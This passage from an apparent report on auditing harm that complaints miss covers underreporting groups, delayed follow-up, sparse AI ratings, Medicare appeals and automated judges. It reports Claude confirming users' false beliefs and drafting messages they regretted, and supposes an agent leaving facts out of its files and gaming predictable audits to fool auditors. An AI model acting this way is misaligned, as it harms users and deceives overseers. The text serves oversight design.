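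Some groups of people complain less readily than others. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018) compared people who complained to the US authorities about dishonest businesses with known victims in law enforcement cases. Relative to how often their residents were victims, heavily Black areas were 44% less likely to complain and heavily Hispanic areas 36% less likely, according to *New report* (2018), a summary by the consumer group Consumer Action.

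In a separate working paper on millions of complaints, however, Raval found that heavily Black communities complain more per head than others. Both findings can be true if people in those communities are victims much more often. With a 44% lower tendency to complain, they would need about 1.8 times as many victims per head just to match other communities' complaint rate. An official who saw only the complaint rates might conclude that these communities complain too readily.

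If nobody has audited the cases, a principal can still estimate a group's minimum risk of harm by comparing its share of the complaints with its share of the population. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) shows that this requires a limit on how many more complaints per harm the group produces than average. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population and 35% of the complaints, a ratio of 1.75. If it produces at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average, its risk of harm must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

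Researchers tested the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid vaccination. It would have singled out men aged 18 to 29 by the end of March 2021, after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the statistical test. The researchers did this analysis in hindsight, already knowing which side effect to look for.

The method is much less useful for groups that underreport harm. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population and suffers harm at twice the rate of everyone else, but reports each harm only a third as often. It will produce only 14% of the complaints and seem to be treated better than average. Only an audit can detect this, and a small group needs a separate, larger sample. If 2% of a chatbot's users are especially easy to manipulate, a random sample of 400 conversations will include only about eight of theirs.

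### Follow cases up after a delay

A case may look harmless when the auditor first examines it but go wrong months later. The auditor should therefore check each case again after a set time, which is the idea behind training chatbots on hindsight feedback. The wait should be the same for both years being compared, because an auditor who examines last year's cases after twelve months and this year's after one month will probably see an improvement even if nothing has changed.

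The follow-up should record what happened as well as how people feel about it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than the baseline to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. In about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or others messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, often immediately. In about 50 other cases, users adopted false beliefs that Claude confirmed, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of this second group still held the beliefs, so they would probably have reported no problem in a satisfaction survey.

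These cases are known only because the users returned to the same conversation and described what had happened. The count leaves out people who regretted a message but never told Claude. A proper follow-up would contact a random sample of users, though some would not reply. The developer may also have replaced the model within a year.

### Check whether the complaint channel changed

Complaints can fall because the form got longer, the deadline got shorter or the office stopped recording some types of complaint. The principal should list all such changes, with their dates, before interpreting the trend. Sending test complaints through the system will show whether they arrive, but not whether real complainants have become more afraid.

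A more informative check is whether the complaint system recorded the harm that the audit found. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* describes such a check. The inspector general identified harm to Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether their own reporting systems had picked it up. The hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 events their answers covered, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Staff often did not regard the event as harm, or said that recording such events was not standard practice.

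In 2012, HHS OIG found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events. If the amount of harm had stayed the same, recording 51% of these events instead of 14% would have more than tripled the hospitals' own counts. A hospital board that judged safety by those counts would have thought care was getting much worse.

Offices can also fail to pass cases on to one another. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had to report 15 of 94 recorded events to outside authorities but reported only 5.

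In the worked example, the auditor could look up how many of the 44 harmful cases drew a complaint. At one complaint for every 18 harmful cases, probably only two or three did, too few to calculate a reliable rate. But the auditor could interview the other 41 or so people to find out whether they never noticed the harm, blamed someone else, decided not to complain, or complained to an office that kept no record.

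### Treat silence as unknown

Most users of an AI product never rate it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows why ratings alone cannot establish whether these users are satisfied. Suppose 1,000 users produce 20 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. All three rows below fit those figures exactly.

| Satisfied users | Share of satisfied users who rate | Share of dissatisfied users who rate |
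|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 3.75% |
| 400 | 5% | 5% |
| 800 | 2.5% | 15% |

Counting only the ratings gives 40% approval, and counting silence as approval gives 97%. There is no reason to prefer either figure, because two observed numbers are not enough to determine three unknowns.

In simulations, the raw average was off by 2.5 percentage points when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to give a rating, and by 43 points when dissatisfied users could be up to 30 times as likely. Adding rough assumptions about how often each kind of user responds brought the error to about 13 points in both cases, which was much better in the second case but worse in the first. Morandi and Viswanathan had calibrated those assumptions to the simulation, so the method could do worse on a real product. They suggest comparing the estimate with a small set of conversations that people have judged.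 In the example, a random sample of 400 conversations would easily distinguish 80% satisfaction from 40%.

Dissatisfied users often don't show it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model flagged some kind of failure in 63% of them, such as a wrong answer or a reply that missed the point. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations, and the failure was clearly visible in only 12%.

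Not every failure in these figures is harmful, and many users sent only one message, so they had no chance to object within the conversation. In longer conversations, 50% of failures showed no sign of a problem. When newer models answered 2,000 of the same opening messages, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this test had no users to react to the answers. It is therefore weak evidence about how today's users respond to mistakes, though it is good evidence that the models improved.

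### Speak for people who cannot complain

Some people will not complain however easy it becomes, because they are too ill, too frightened or unaware that anything has happened, so someone else has to look into their cases. Some ombudsmen, who are independent officials that investigate on the public's behalf, can visit institutions without waiting for a complaint. An appointed advocate speaks for a particular person, such as a nursing-home resident with dementia who has no relatives nearby. Automatic review sends a decision to a second reviewer even if nobody appeals.

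None of the field experiments described earlier tested an ombudsman's office, but the volunteers in China and the telephone interviewers in Bangladesh show that outsiders can help when the people affected don't complain. An advocate the agent selects or pays may achieve as little as the comment forms that neighbourhood heads handed out in Java.

The best evidence for automatic review comes from the Medicare Advantage denials that patients don't appeal. A random sample of 400 of the roughly 3.6 million from 2024 would estimate the share that were mistakes to within 5 percentage points, enough to tell whether it was closer to 10% or 80%. Reviewing all of them would take nearly eight times as many reviews as that year's appeals did.

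KFF's figures suggest that reviewers would find many mistakes. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, and more than eight in ten appeals still succeeded. If people had already been appealing most of the strong cases in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen. This evidence is only suggestive, because the denials may have changed over those years.

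Appeal counts can also direct attention to the wrong place. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 19.6% of denials for non-emergency ambulance journeys, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. They appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and supplies, such as powered wheelchairs, but 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appeal about equipment, but a principal who followed the number of appeals would look at ambulances first and might never find out whether that explains the higher success rate.

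These figures show that the cases sent to automatic review would probably include mistakes, but a reviewer might not catch them. An appeal can add missing paperwork or a doctor's explanation, while a reviewer who sees only the original file may repeat the original mistake. Automatic review also misses treatment that doctors have stopped requesting because they expect a refusal.

### Combine user reports with sampling

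Random samples are good for measuring problems that auditors already know how to recognise, but user reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose permanent systems that collect reports about a particular AI product and look for patterns in them. They contrast two existing American systems. The consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, while the administrators of the vaccine database look across many reports for side effects that appear unusually often.

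The proposal also allows reports from people who never used the product. In one example, someone reports that a chatbot has spent two weeks calling their partner a "chosen one". Such a report could reveal the kind of harm that Claude's users did not recognise in themselves. An auditor could then search a random sample of conversations for the same pattern to estimate how common it is, which can't be done from the reports alone.

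AI models can read far more conversations than people can, but they are poor substitutes for users. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, for instance by deleting the part of a database command that keeps it from erasing every user record. They then asked other models to improve the answers, with or without feedback about the error.

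| Model that revised the answers | Errors fixed without feedback | Errors fixed with feedback | Times an AI judge chose the only corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |

The last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the error and the revision without it did not. The judge had the most trouble with errors that the larger model could not fix without feedback. In a further test, a model was also worse at judging the cases in which it had needed feedback itself. An automated auditor may therefore overlook the mistakes that an AI system cannot catch in its own work.

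The judge did worse with feedback from real conversations, choosing the corrected version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These results are less certain because the automatic check of whether a revision fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human reviewers.

### What audits cost and what they miss

At $20 a case, the two audits in the worked example would cost $16,000, but two audits of 78,000 cases each would cost about $3.1 million. Olken's road audits prevented theft worth more than they cost, but a principal cannot count on the same result when harm is rare or hard to value in money. Outside auditors also need steady funding. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that many depend on foundations and that some disappear, as happened to UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay.

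Auditors' mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and an automated auditor catches every harmful one but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 1.10% of all conversations. If harm then falls by 40%, it will flag about 1.06%, a difference that could easily go unnoticed. People need to check the flagged conversations before anyone calculates a trend.

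Concealment can mislead an auditor as well as a complainant. Suppose 12.5% of cases are harmful in both years, but the agent starts leaving relevant facts out of its files, so the auditor recognises 80% of the harmful cases in the first year and only 48% in the second. The audited harm rate will fall from 10% to 6%, the same false 40% improvement as in the complaints. To check for this, someone can slip cases with known faults into the sample, like Don-Yehiya and colleagues' planted errors, and count how many the auditor finds. These cases need to resemble the agent's current work, because last year's faults may be easier to spot.

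Auditors' standards can also change. Facebook's prevalence figures, for example, changed when Meta retrained the reviewers who label its samples. If the retrained reviewers relabeled some of the old cases, auditors could estimate how much of a change came from the reviewers.

An agent can adapt to any audit that it can predict. Polluters cut emissions on days when they knew a monitor would be running, and village officials in Java gave paid work to relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. Audits are harder to predict if auditors choose cases after the agent has finished with them and vary what they examine. A developer also needs at least one audit whose results never feed into the model's training or the staff's bonuses. Otherwise, the audit score becomes another target. But if auditors change all their questions every year, nobody can compare the results, so some questions have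 to stay the same even though the agent may learn them.
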